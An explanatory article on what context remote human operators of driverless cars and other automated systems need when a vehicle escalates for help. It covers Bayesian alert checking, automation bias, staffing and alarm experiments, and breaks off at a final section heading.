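# What a remote human operator needs to see when an automated system asks for help

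## How an automated system asks a remote human for help

Driverless cars, delivery drones and monitored alarm systems handle most situations on their own and pass some of the rest to a remote operator, a person in another place. Everything the operator knows about the scene comes over a data link. The system's designer has to choose whether that link carries a bare signal that something needs attention, live video, a drawing of the objects the software has detected, a recording of the last half-minute, or some mixture. Most of the public evidence on that choice comes from road vehicles, where the mechanics are also easiest to follow.

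Suppose a driverless car reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the driving, cannot determine whether they close the left lane or the right one. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a public explainer by the American robotaxi company, describes a case like this, in which the car contacts an operator to confirm which lane the cones close. The escalation is the moment when the case goes to a person.

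### From trigger to answer

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, ties remote help to a situation that the automated driving system (ADS) "cannot manage". Companies differ on when a vehicle should ask for help. When US senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them in February 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as its example. Waymo's letter describes a wider trigger, in which its cars also send requests when the ADS could proceed with confidence but more context might still help. With a trigger that wide, many requests end without an operator's answer. Waymo told the senator that the ADS resolves the vast majority before an operator answers, but it gave no figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey,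 reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often operators step in.

The ADS remains in control of the car until somebody answers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote that its vehicles first make a safe manoeuvre such as a controlled stop, and that most exchanges happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. If nobody responds, Aurora's trucks must act on their own, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Such a fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition includes stops in the travel lane as well as on the shoulder, so a car can meet it while blocking the only open lane beside the cones. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions whether stopping is always the safe choice. In many of the incidents it reviews,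 first responders had to reach remote assistance or disable the self-driving functions by hand.

Meanwhile, software looks for a free operator. Waymo's system matches the request with someone from a pool who is certified for that type of task. At Tesla, operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype in which the operator first sees a notification with the vehicle's identity, the issue and its position. Even an operator with seven screens therefore has little more than an alert for the first few seconds. The latest video, a map, the vehicle's technical state and a suggested action appear after the operator clicks "Accept".

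The vehicle's sensors produce so much data that onboard software has to encode it for the network, sometimes after stitching several camera views together. Software at the operator's desk then decodes the data and lays it out on the screens. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, point out that what the desk can show depends partly on how the vehicle altered the data before sending it. Schrank and colleagues add that any of these steps can introduce distortions.

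The operator now looks at the cones, works out what they mean and answers. The answer can be a few words, such as "the right lane". It can be permission to proceed, as in SAE International's example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane, which an operator recognises on camera as an empty bag. It can also be a path, which the operator creates by clicking a few waypoints on a map. Software joins them into a line, and the car receives the line. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that in the systems companies have shown publicly, the vehicle's own software mostly stays active and takes this kind of advice, which the operator enters with a mouse and keyboard.

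The car does not have to follow the remote human's suggestion. May Mobility, which operates driverless shuttles, wrote that its automated driving system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo points to a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then goes once the road clears. All seven companies gave the senator a similar assurance, but these are their own descriptions of their designs.

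The ADS can check whether a cyclist is in the way, but it has no such check on whether the operator read the cones correctly, because it asked for help when it had no reliable reading of its own. Shi and colleagues identify a related weakness. An operator's answer may lead the ADS to disregard an object it had detected, or to enter an area outside the conditions it was designed for. They argue that the ADS can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, and the operator has to keep watching until the manoeuvre is over. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A check for obstacles would not be expected to catch this, because the error was about what the scene meant.

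If the ADS accepts the answer, the car drives on and the operator becomes available for other requests. If the exchange fails, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

The cone exchange is an example of remote assistance, in which a person supplies information or advice and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. The two can look identical to someone watching the operator, so Shi and colleagues distinguish them by where the person's input enters the driving software. They split that software into three stages: Sense (what is around the car), Plan (where to go) and Act (moving the wheels and brakes). "The cones close the right lane" enters at Sense and a path through the left lane enters at Plan, so both count as assistance. A command that goes straight to the steering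 or brakes enters at Act and counts as remote driving. An operator could therefore hold a steering wheel and still be assisting, provided the car treats the wheel's movement as a hint about how to interpret the object ahead.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of control methods at road works, classifies drawing a trajectory as assistance but notes that other researchers have classified it as driving. Some companies use both assistance and driving. Tesla, for example, permits direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

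Continuous monitoring is a separate activity. *Introducing ROADS* describes remote monitoring as a one-way stream of information from vehicle to operator, and *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) also allows for very limited intervention. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being available to respond by explaining that someone who notices a ringing telephone was not necessarily monitoring it. In most of the services that have described their remote assistance, operators respond when a vehicle requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that operators do not continuously watch any vehicle or group of vehicles, which would be impractical with about 70 of them on duty for a fleet of 3,000. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, says that its staff do monitor the fleet, but they too stay out of a car's decisions until its ADS sends a request.

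The operator who gets the cone question has probably not seen this street today, and half a minute ago may have been looking at a double-parked van in another city. A driver in the car would have felt it slow down and watched the cones come up. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) write in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* that someone who "drops in" on a vehicle must first become aware of the remote scene, usually through a screen with a restricted view and only flat cues to depth.

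### What the operator has to work out

What is missing is called situation awareness. Mutzenich and colleagues call human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's model the most cited account of it, and Schrank and colleagues apply her 1995 version to remote operators. The model has three levels.

Perception comes first, when the operator picks out the cones, the lane markings, a parked works truck and a man in a yellow jacket. Comprehension is understanding what these mean together. The cones run in a slanting line from the kerb, so they close the right lane, and the one alone in the left lane is a stray. Prediction, which Endsley calls projection, is foreseeing what happens next, such as the van alongside having to merge within a few car lengths, or the man stepping out to fetch the stray cone. An operator can see every cone and still give the wrong answer by misunderstanding what they mean. A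 correct answer can also turn out badly if the operator did not foresee the man stepping out.

Schrank and colleagues treat the levels as a sequence in which a person has to reach the lower levels before the higher ones. Mutzenich and colleagues are less sure. They had ten British drivers watch eight silent clips of ordinary roads and say, when each clip stopped, what was happening and what would happen next. Comprehension and prediction were hard to separate in the drivers' answers. Ten people watching clips at home is weak evidence, and none of them had to answer a vehicle's question, but the result fits the cone example fairly well. Someone who knows how road crews usually lay out a closure will look for the slanting line of cones, and will find the stray cone because it breaks the pattern. The three levels are still useful for asking which part of the job a piece of information helps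 with, as long as nobody assumes they happen in a fixed order.

### Latency and handling time

Arguments about remote operators often confuse latency with handling time. Latency is the time data take to travel between the machine and the operator. Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Handling time runs from when the operator receives the request to when they answer it, and they spend most of it looking and thinking. Neither measure includes any wait for a free operator, which comes before handling time.

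Network delay is much shorter than the time a human operator takes to respond. In the simulator study by Schrank and colleagues, 34 participants took on average between 6 and 7.5 seconds to accept a request and then between 29 and 54 seconds to complete it, depending on the task and how much else they had to keep in mind. Two trips over Waymo's slower link would add half a second. Waymo says its average time from request to response is "a matter of seconds", which suggests simpler questions or more practised staff than in the simulator study, but is still long enough for several round trips.

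Latency is the most important delay in remote driving because it affects every steering correction. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard has identified an equivalent limit for remote assistance. If live video arrives a quarter of a second late, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second is always 1.25 metres from where the operator sees them. If the operator has only a single photograph, the gap grows while they think, and after 40 seconds the cyclist has travelled 200 metres.

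### What can travel over the link

The table lists the main kinds of information that can come with an escalation, from least to most. "Sensor context" here means everything beyond the bare alert, which is the evidence that lets an operator judge the case.

| What arrives | What it physically consists of | At the cones |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | A short data message that triggers a sound or a line on a screen | Car 212 needs attention |
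| Alert with a reason | The same message with an event code, which the screen turns into words, and often a map position | Car 212 has an unclear lane closure |
| Question with fixed answers | A line of text and a few buttons; the reply goes back as a code that the ADS can process | Which lane do the cones close: left, right or neither? |
| Still image | One compressed frame from one camera | The cones at a single instant |
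| Live cameras | Compressed video from several exterior cameras, sometimes with sound | The cones, the traffic and the man in the yellow jacket, all moving |
| 3D perception model | Positions, sizes and types of detected objects, plus lanes and paths, which software draws as a scene | A marker for each cone that the software has detected |
| Replay | Stored video or stored 3D scenes from before the operator joined, which the operator can rewind | The truck that clipped the cones |
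| Proposed plan | A path or manoeuvre that the ADS has computed, with a way to approve or change it | A line through the left lane |

The order roughly follows how much the operator has to work with, not the volume of data. A proposed path may be just a list of points, and a 3D scene drawn from a list of objects can take far less capacity than the video the software derived it from.

The 3D perception model shows the software's interpretation of the street, so a cone that the software missed appears in the camera picture but not in the model. An overlay draws the detected objects, or the raw sensor data, on top of the camera picture, where a cone without an outline would stand out.

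Working systems combine the rows. Waymo's explainer describes a question accompanied by live exterior camera feeds, a 3D representation and the ability to rewind. Motional's cars send context and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. Zoox's operator tool shows what the ADS detects by sight and sound, along with its planned next action.

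## The reasoning for and against sending more context

An operator who receives a bare alert can act on it or ignore it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give remote smoke detectors as an example of alarms that leave people in this position. An operator who can look at other data has a third option, which is to check that data before deciding. Manzey et al. call this a cross-check. The argument for sending sensor context is that cross-checks prevent mistakes, while the argument against it is that they take time and use data, and that some of what appears on the operator's screen can make the answer worse.

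### What a check is worth

How useful a check is depends on how often the alerts are right, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. In an example with invented numbers, a car's detector scans for dangerous objects in the lane ahead, and the car escalates whenever the detector fires. The hazard is real in 5% of the cases the detector examines. The detector fires in 95% of those cases and in 10% of the harmless ones.

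Out of 10,000 cases, 500 are hazards and the detector fires for 475 of them. The other 9,500 are harmless and it fires for 950 of those. The operator therefore gets 1,425 alerts:

P(hazard | alert) = 475 / (475 + 950) = 1/3

The detector catches 95% of hazards but still produces more false alarms than true ones, because harmless cases outnumber hazards by 19 to 1 and it fires in 10% of them. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly be wrong when it sounds. Cutting the detector's false-positive rate from 10% to 5% would raise the share of correct alerts to half. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* works through a breathalyser example in which a rise in the false-positive rate from zero to 10%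 cuts the share of correct positives from 100% to 50%.

Manzey and colleagues note that when operators can't check alerts, someone who weighed the expected consequences would follow every alert or none. If one alert in three is right, following them all is better when a missed hazard is more than twice as bad as a needless response. Many people instead follow alarms about as often as they expect them to be right, which is called probability matching. This is a bad strategy here because an operator who acts on a third of the alerts, without knowing which are right, dismisses on average two thirds of the real hazards.

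Now suppose the operator has a camera feed. On camera they recognise 98% of the real hazards (the sensitivity of the check) and correctly clear 95% of the false alarms (its specificity). They confirm 465.5 of the 475 true alerts and 47.5 of the 950 false ones:

P(hazard | alert, camera confirms) = 465.5 / (465.5 + 47.5) ≈ 91%

P(hazard | alert, camera does not confirm) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 902.5) ≈ 1%

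The check gives an operator who knew only that there was a one-in-three chance of a hazard a strong reason to act one way or the other. This is the simplest argument for sending rich context, and it fits the view of Mutzenich and colleagues that people who are not at the scene need plenty of information from several perspectives. However, context sent with an escalation cannot help with cases that are never escalated, such as the 25 hazards the detector missed.

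### When the evidence repeats the machine's mistake

The camera calculation makes the big assumption that the operator and the detector make mistakes independently. This assumption fails badly if the operator's only evidence is the 3D perception model.

Suppose the detector has fired at a phantom, an object that exists only in the software's output, perhaps because of a reflection off wet tarmac. The 3D model draws its objects from the same software. Say the phantom also appears in the model in half of the false alarms, and the operator, who sees an object exactly where the alert placed it, confirms the hazard every time. In the other half the phantom is absent, and the operator makes the same 5% of mistakes as before. The chance of a wrong confirmation is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, which means 499 of the 950 false alarms:

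P(hazard | alert, 3D model confirms) = 465.5 / (465.5 + 498.75) ≈ 48%

Even after the operator finds what they were looking for, the probability is only about one half. If the phantom appeared in the model every time, confirmation would leave the probability at about a third, where it started.

| What the operator does with the 1,425 alerts | Real hazards dismissed | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
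| Acts on all of them | 0 | 950 |
| Ignores all of them | 475 | 0 |
| Acts on a random third | 317 | 317 |
| Checks each on camera | about 10 | about 48 |
| Checks each in the 3D model only | about 10 | about 499 |

Raw video is not fully independent either, because the detector may well have used the same cameras. Low sun on a lens, for example, can fool both the software and the operator. If that happened in only one false alarm in ten, the probability that an alarm confirmed on video was real would fall from 91% to 77%.

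The operator is unlikely to make this correction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. In its medical example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI had simply read the same X-ray as the doctor, its flag would add very little, but a doctor who neglected the correlation would still feel close to 83% sure. The operator with the 3D model is in the same position, feeling 91% sure when the evidence supports only 48%.

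Amin and colleagues measure the problem with an overlap coefficient, which is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In their model, the benefit of adding the AI's signal is the value of its new information minus a penalty for how badly the person combines it with what they already knew. A perfect reasoner incurs no penalty and so is never harmed by more information, but a person who double-counts can be. When overlap is high, the model predicts that such a person does better without the AI's signal, however capable the AI is. This result is theoretical and concerns idealised people estimating a single quantity, not operators looking at a street. It still undermines the common assumption that extra information is at worst useless.

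When designers choose what to send the operator, the source of the evidence matters more than the amount. A microphone or camera that the detector did not use may do more to establish whether an object is real than a detailed 3D scene. The 3D scene is still useful because it shows why the car asked for help. If it shows a box around an object that isn't there, a camera picture beside it lets the operator see that the road is empty, but without the picture the box looks like confirmation that the object is real.

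### The price in time

The most practical objection to sending more context is that operators need time to look at it, and each one serves many vehicles. Waymo has a fleet of 3,000 and roughly 70 operators on duty, or about 43 vehicles per operator. Request rates are not public, but if we assume two requests per vehicle per hour, each operator would receive about 86 requests an hour.

If an operator handles each request in 15 seconds, the work takes 21 minutes of the hour, or 36% of their time. If extra views and replays raise handling time to 40 seconds, it takes 57 minutes, or 95%. Forty seconds is plausible because it falls within the range that Schrank and colleagues measured in their simulator.

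At 95% load, requests start to queue. A standard queueing model, with requests arriving at random and handling times that vary, gives an average wait of about 7 seconds if all 70 operators share a single queue. A 5% rise in requests would bring the load to about 100%, and from there the queue would keep growing. Assuming a single queue is optimistic, because Waymo certifies its operators for particular types of request. With separate pools of ten operators at the same load, the model gives an average wait of about 70 seconds, which is longer than the handling time. At 36% load, there is practically no wait in either arrangement.

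Requests also tend to bunch, since one flooded underpass can stop a dozen cars. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) treats remote-centre staffing as a trade-off between the number of agents, the reliability of the support and the safety of the vehicles. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support a national fleet in normal times, but the same staff would face 147,000 requests if all the vehicles needed a remote driver at once.

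That estimate also shows how much the objection depends on the request rate. It assumes that each request takes five minutes to handle and that there is one request per 397 hours of operation, the rate at which Waymo's ADS disengaged in Californian testing in 2018. At that rate, 43 vehicles would take up less than 1% of an operator's time, and the company could send as much video as it liked. But a disengagement in a test is not the same as a request for advice, and Waymo's cars now ask even when they could proceed. The true rate for such a service is therefore probably much higher, though whether it is anywhere near two an hour is unknown.

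A company can also manage longer handling times without making cars wait longer. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or move sessions to another centre if needed. More context may not lengthen the exchange at all, because an operator who can see at once what the car is asking about may answer faster than one who has to work it out from a single grainy picture. The increase from 15 to 40 seconds is an assumption that experiments can test.

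### Attention, bandwidth and bystanders

Even with unlimited time, an operator given more views would not always see more. If an operator cycles through eight camera views, spending one second on each, every view goes unwatched for seven seconds at a time, which is long enough for a child to walk off the pavement and into the lane. The rear and side views are also mostly irrelevant if the car needs help with cones ahead. Defenders of sending more views can reply that the operator does not know in advance where the important thing is, and that a rear view matters a great deal when a car is about to reverse. Both points are correct, and they suggest that the useful number of views depends on what the car needs help with.

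Video also has to travel over a mobile network. For example, five cameras at 3 megabits per second each would need an upload of 15 megabits per second, while a list of 200 detected objects, with 50 bytes for each and ten updates a second, would need 0.8 megabits per second. When the connection weakens, the sending software usually lowers the picture quality or the frame rate, so an extra camera may make all the others blurrier. The network may well be at its worst when the operator needs it most, for example when a street festival has filled the area with phones. Figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected from Motional show some sign of the burden. Data took 300 milliseconds to get from the vehicle to the operator but only 80 to come back. The volume of sensor data is a plausible reason for the difference, although the office does not give one.

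The cameras also record bystanders, such as a pedestrian outside a clinic, who have not accepted the company's terms as passengers have. Each extra feed, replay or stored session shows more of these people to more employees. Markey's office adds that operators abroad may work under foreign data-protection laws instead of American ones. Some companies limit what operators can see or what is kept. Motional's operators have no access to cabin cameras or sound. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to operators after a session ends, but it records the operators' screens for training and improvement, so some of the images may survive.

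A 3D model that shows a pedestrian as a grey box protects the pedestrian's privacy and needs little bandwidth, but it is also the kind of evidence most likely to repeat the software's mistake. A company that replaced video with 3D scenes to protect bystanders would weaken the operator's check on the software.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Sensor context usually includes some of the machine's own output, such as an outline around an object, a question or a proposed path. This can distort the operator's judgement through anchoring and automation bias, both well known to psychologists. In anchoring, people start from an initial figure or suggestion and adjust, usually too little. In automation bias, people tend to let a machine's output replace their own checking, so they follow bad advice or overlook a problem because no alarm went off.

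Anchoring and automation bias are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. An anchored operator looks at the cones but starts from the system's suggestion that the right lane is closed, so holding back the suggestion until they have formed a view should help. An operator with automation bias barely looks at what is already on the screen and would ignore another camera feed too.

The wording of a question can be enough to anchor an operator. "Do the cones close the right lane?" suggests an answer more than "Which lane do the cones close?" does. Motional and May Mobility let operators approve plans that the vehicle proposes, which is quick and sensible when the plan is good. But approving takes one click and working out an alternative takes longer, so an operator in a hurry has a reason to agree. Companies may unintentionally add to this pressure by timing operators. Waymo measures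 correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time taken to connect and resolve a request. A 3D scene can also mislead operators. Unless the designer deliberately shows uncertainty, an object the system is unsure about has the same crisp edges as a certain one, even though uncertainty was the reason for the call.

Explaining the machine's suggestion may not keep operators from relying on it too much. Amin and colleagues cite studies where explanations of an AI's decisions failed to reduce overreliance, and some where they increased it. They also cite work on interventions that force people to think before accepting advice. For a remote operator, this could mean having to mark the closed lane before seeing the proposed path.

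In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculate how much harm misplaced trust can do. They use d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory of how well a person or device separates signals from noise. A d′ of 0 is pure guessing, and higher is better. They assume that the person and the alert draw on uncorrelated information, which is a generous assumption, as the phantom example shows. A person and an alert that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alert's d′ is only 0.5, the pair can reach at most 1.08, so the alert adds almost nothing. People reach these maximums only if they give the alert exactly the right weight, and someone who trusts a weak alert too much performs worse than they would alone.

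In the same analysis, the pair with a d′ of 1 each reaches only 1.3 together, partly because the alert is a plain yes or no. If the device also sent the strength of its evidence, the pair's maximum d′ would be the square root of 1² + 1², or about 1.41. A confidence score takes only a few bytes, so this extra context adds very little to the message, though the operator still has to know how to use it.

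Meyer and Kuchar's review of laboratory work found that participants mostly trusted alerts too little, giving cues less weight than they deserved. In one early study, however, people with a highly valid visual cue seemed to pay less attention to the sound they were supposed to detect, even though the sound alone was better evidence. A remote operator whose vehicle is nearly always right is in a similar position, and may stop looking carefully once the ADS is wrong only in unusual cases.

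The operator's own evidence can also protect against a bad suggestion from the automated system. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates how much a person's choice depends on an automated classification, and finds that this dependence falls as the person's own ability to detect the target rises. A clear camera picture should therefore reduce the influence of a bad suggestion, provided that the operator looks at the picture.

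### Opening context in layers

Most of these drawbacks come from context that the question did not require, which suggests a compromise in which the vehicle sends what the question needs and the operator can open more. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the company says that different requests need different tools. A picture of the back seat is enough to find a spilled drink, but planning a path around a fallen tree takes several outside views and some idea of what is approaching from behind.

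For the cones, the first layer might show the question and the front camera, with the side cameras and a replay one click away. The 3D model and the proposed path could come last, after the operator has had a chance to assess the street independently. If the operator can answer four out of five requests from the first layer in 15 seconds each, and the rest take 40 seconds, the average is 20 seconds. Under the earlier staffing assumptions, the operator would then be busy 48% of the time instead of 95%. The vehicle would also send fewer pictures of bystanders.

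This arrangement matches how Manzey and colleagues describe decisions about alarms. A person first judges whether the alarm is plausible enough to follow or implausible enough to dismiss, and checks only if neither is clear. But an operator who has misread the first layer may feel sure and not open the next one. If the man in the yellow jacket is standing just outside the front camera's view, nothing in the picture will prompt the operator to look for him.

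The designer cannot rely entirely on operators to look for more context themselves. It would make sense for the relevant views to open automatically when a wrong answer could be dangerous, as it was when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus because an operator gave it incorrect information, or when only the machine's own model supports the alert. At 48%, the operator is about as uncertain as possible, which is when independent evidence helps most.

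Layers also need preparation, because an operator cannot open a replay the car did not record, and a video stream that takes five seconds to start will discourage operators from asking for it. The car can save bandwidth by keeping recent footage on board and sending it only on request, but its cameras still record everyone who walks past.

### When the machine should stop first

Every argument so far applies only if the operator has time to look. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 200 metres in 15 seconds. If harm could arrive before an answer, it doesn't matter whether the operator gets a photograph or eight live feeds, and the ADS has to brake or move out of danger by itself. The companies say they design for this. Waymo states in its letter that remote assistance is not meant for real-time collision avoidance. Its requests for an operator to confirm a collision should arrive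 in about 100 milliseconds, but the car pulls over either way.

The invented numbers support stopping even when a human could answer fairly soon. Although an alert that is right one time in three is a poor reason to close a road, it strongly justifies braking, because a needless stop is usually far less than half as bad as hitting someone. Once the car has stopped, the operator uses the evidence to decide whether it can go.

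The camera check is weaker here than it looked. Compared with treating every alert as real, it avoids about 902 needless responses but wrongly dismisses about 10 hazards, or one for every 95 responses avoided. If driving into the hazard is more than 95 times as bad as staying put for a while, a camera view that shows no hazard is not enough by itself to justify moving off. Hitting a person in front of the wheels is surely much more than 95 times as bad as a short wait. When there may be a person there, the car should stay where it is while the operator tries another camera or watches a little longer, and the ADS should make its own check before it moves.

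Staying put can also be dangerous. A car on a railway crossing, for example, should not sit there while someone studies the video. In such places the ADS needs a safe move it can make without waiting for anybody. Elsewhere, a reasonable rule is that a vehicle may need a person's approval to start moving again but should never need approval to stop.

### What experiments can test

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that nobody can settle by argument, such as how much longer people take with more views, and how readily they believe a phantom. The arguments do make some predictions that could turn out to be false:

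- If people can check an alert, they should ignore fewer real ones, and the gain should be large where most alerts are false. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when an alert was as likely to be right as wrong, and less often when checking took more effort or other tasks were pressing.
- Operators who see only the 3D model should do about as well as operators with cameras when the software is right, and much worse when it has invented or missed an object. They should also be too confident in those cases. An experiment in which the software never errs cannot detect this difference, however many people take part.
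- Extra views should improve accuracy only up to a point, after which handling time rises and accuracy stays flat or falls. If handling time does not rise, the staffing objection loses most of its force.
- A wrong suggestion should do more harm if the operator sees it before the camera picture than after, and less harm if the picture is clear.
- Layered context should come close to the accuracy of full context in less time. It should fail in cases where the first layer looks complete and is not, so a fair test has to include some of those.

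## Experiments on alarms with and without the evidence behind them

Four experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the closest laboratory match to the remote operator's problem. Some participants saw only a warning light, while others could also look at the data behind it. The 256 students played operators in a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system inspected each container of product and showed a green light if the quality seemed fine and a red one if it did not. The participant then had five seconds to let the container through or send it back for rework. Meanwhile, participants had to keep ordering chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the result. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5. The points became a cash bonus.

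The alarm caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept those rates fixed and varied how many containers were bad, from 5% in one group to 81% in another. As in the earlier Bayes example, this changed how often an alarm was right, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. All participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the system erred, so they didn't have to guess how far to trust it.

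### Ignoring alarms that are usually wrong

Of the 256 participants, 56 had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the session, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time acted on only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time acted on almost all of them. Psychologists call this neglect of alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. It can also slow people's responses. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues recount, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were right, but slowly when only 25% were.

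The average response rates looked like probability matching, but individual participants varied. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring nearly every alarm was a reasonable strategy for the 16 who did it. The two kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so when fewer than half the alarms were right, ignoring them all gave the best score on the containers and left more time for orders. The same habit would be dangerous in a job where missing a hazard is far worse than responding needlessly. For such jobs, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding instruction to respond to every alarm if the operator cannot check them. Where more than half the alarms are right, they suggest automating the response, since people follow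 nearly all of those alarms anyway.

### Checking reduces neglect but takes time

Another 80 participants did the same job with a "check" button. They picked the container from a list, waited two seconds and saw a heat image that showed for certain whether it was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not place orders.

Letting people check the evidence behind the alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. People checked most alarms, even when nine out of ten were false, and made the correct decision after 98% of them. In two further experiments, with 60 participants each, checking took longer or people had more to do.

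| What participants had | Time per check | Other tasks | Ignored nearly every alarm when only 10% were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light only | No check possible | Ordering | 7 of 12 people |
| Light and data | About 8 seconds | Ordering | 0 of 16 |
| Light and data, slower check | About 14 seconds | Ordering | 1 of 12 |
| Light and data, more work | About 8 seconds | Ordering and changing coolant | 3 of 12 |

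People followed most of the highly reliable alarms without checking, but they went on checking the unreliable ones. The prediction that they would check most when an alarm was as likely to be right as wrong was therefore only half correct. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although either mistake lost them two points.

People were more accurate with bad alarms than with fairly good ones, because they followed more of the fairly good ones without checking. They decided correctly after 98% of alarms in the group where 10% of alarms were right, and after 82% in the group where 70% were right.

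People who could check the alarms placed fewer orders when the alarms were right half the time or less. These three groups placed about 61 orders per 100 containers, compared with 75 among people who could not check. The points give a rough idea of whether checking was worthwhile. In the group with the least reliable alarms, about four alarms per 100 containers were true. Catching all four instead of ignoring them gained 16 points, but placing 14 fewer orders lost 21. Where half the alarms were right, about 26 were true, so catching them gained more than 100 points for a similar loss of orders. This estimate is crude because it compares different people and uses the average drop in orders across the three groups.

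Checking shifted some of the penalty to lost time, and with equal penalties, checking the worst alarms was not quite worthwhile. It would have been worthwhile if the penalty for passing a bad container had been four points instead of two. In remote driving, the difference between the penalties for a missed hazard and a short delay is much larger than that.

Nearly doubling the time per check made people check only slightly less. Extra work reduced checking more. When participants also had to open and close valves to change coolant, they ignored most of the alarms that were right 10% of the time and followed most of those that were right 70% of the time. With 12 people per group, the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern matters for staffing because a remote operator with a growing queue may stop checking even if the camera view is one click away. Making the check a few seconds faster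 may not prevent this.

Workload also affected what people did when no alarm sounded. Participants with access to the data could inspect containers that had received a green light. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, people with one other task went from checking almost none of these containers to checking about 40%, while people with two other tasks checked only about 9%. Busy remote staff may likewise miss hazards that their vehicles fail to report.

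The heat image was always right, which favors the case for sending evidence. A camera view at dusk may leave an operator unsure even after a careful look. Manzey and colleagues say it is still unknown how much uncertainty a check must remove before people behave as they did here.

### Alarms that state how sure they are

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey describe two ways to give people more information about a doubtful alarm. One is access to the underlying data. The other is a likelihood alarm, which uses more than two states to show how probable a real problem is, for example amber for "possible" and red for "probable".

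Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Their participants' main job was a tracking task, but they also had to decide from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. An automatic monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and inform their decisions, without necessarily demanding more attention. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other source of information.

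The 1,425 alerts from the earlier example, of which 475 were real, illustrate the benefit. Suppose the detector labels 500 alerts "probable", of which 400 are real, and 925 "possible", of which 75 are real. The operator can treat the first group as urgent and check the second. But an operator who ignores the "possible" alerts will miss 75 of the 475 real hazards, or 16%. The same software also produces both the alert and the label, so a phantom detected with high confidence will be labeled "probable".

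In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser recommended the wrong direction in four of the 32 situations that required a turn. Showing its confidence beside each recommendation did not improve people's trust, their use of the advice or the safety of their manoeuvres. The confidence rating was tied to how difficult the situation was, and people already followed the advice less often in difficult situations. The rating may have failed to help because it added little to what they had noticed themselves.

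Explaining the adviser's criteria before the task worked better. In a separate experiment with 72 psychology students, Pharmer and colleagues told participants that the adviser considered safety, efficiency and the rules on which ship gives way. People followed its advice more often than in an earlier study, and their manoeuvres were safer. However, the adviser in the earlier study had not considered the give-way rules, so the advice had changed as well as the explanation. The improvement may have come partly from advice that fitted what participants had already learned about navigation. If the explanation did help, remote operators could learn the criteria in training and would not need to read them during a request.

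### An amber border for stationary cars

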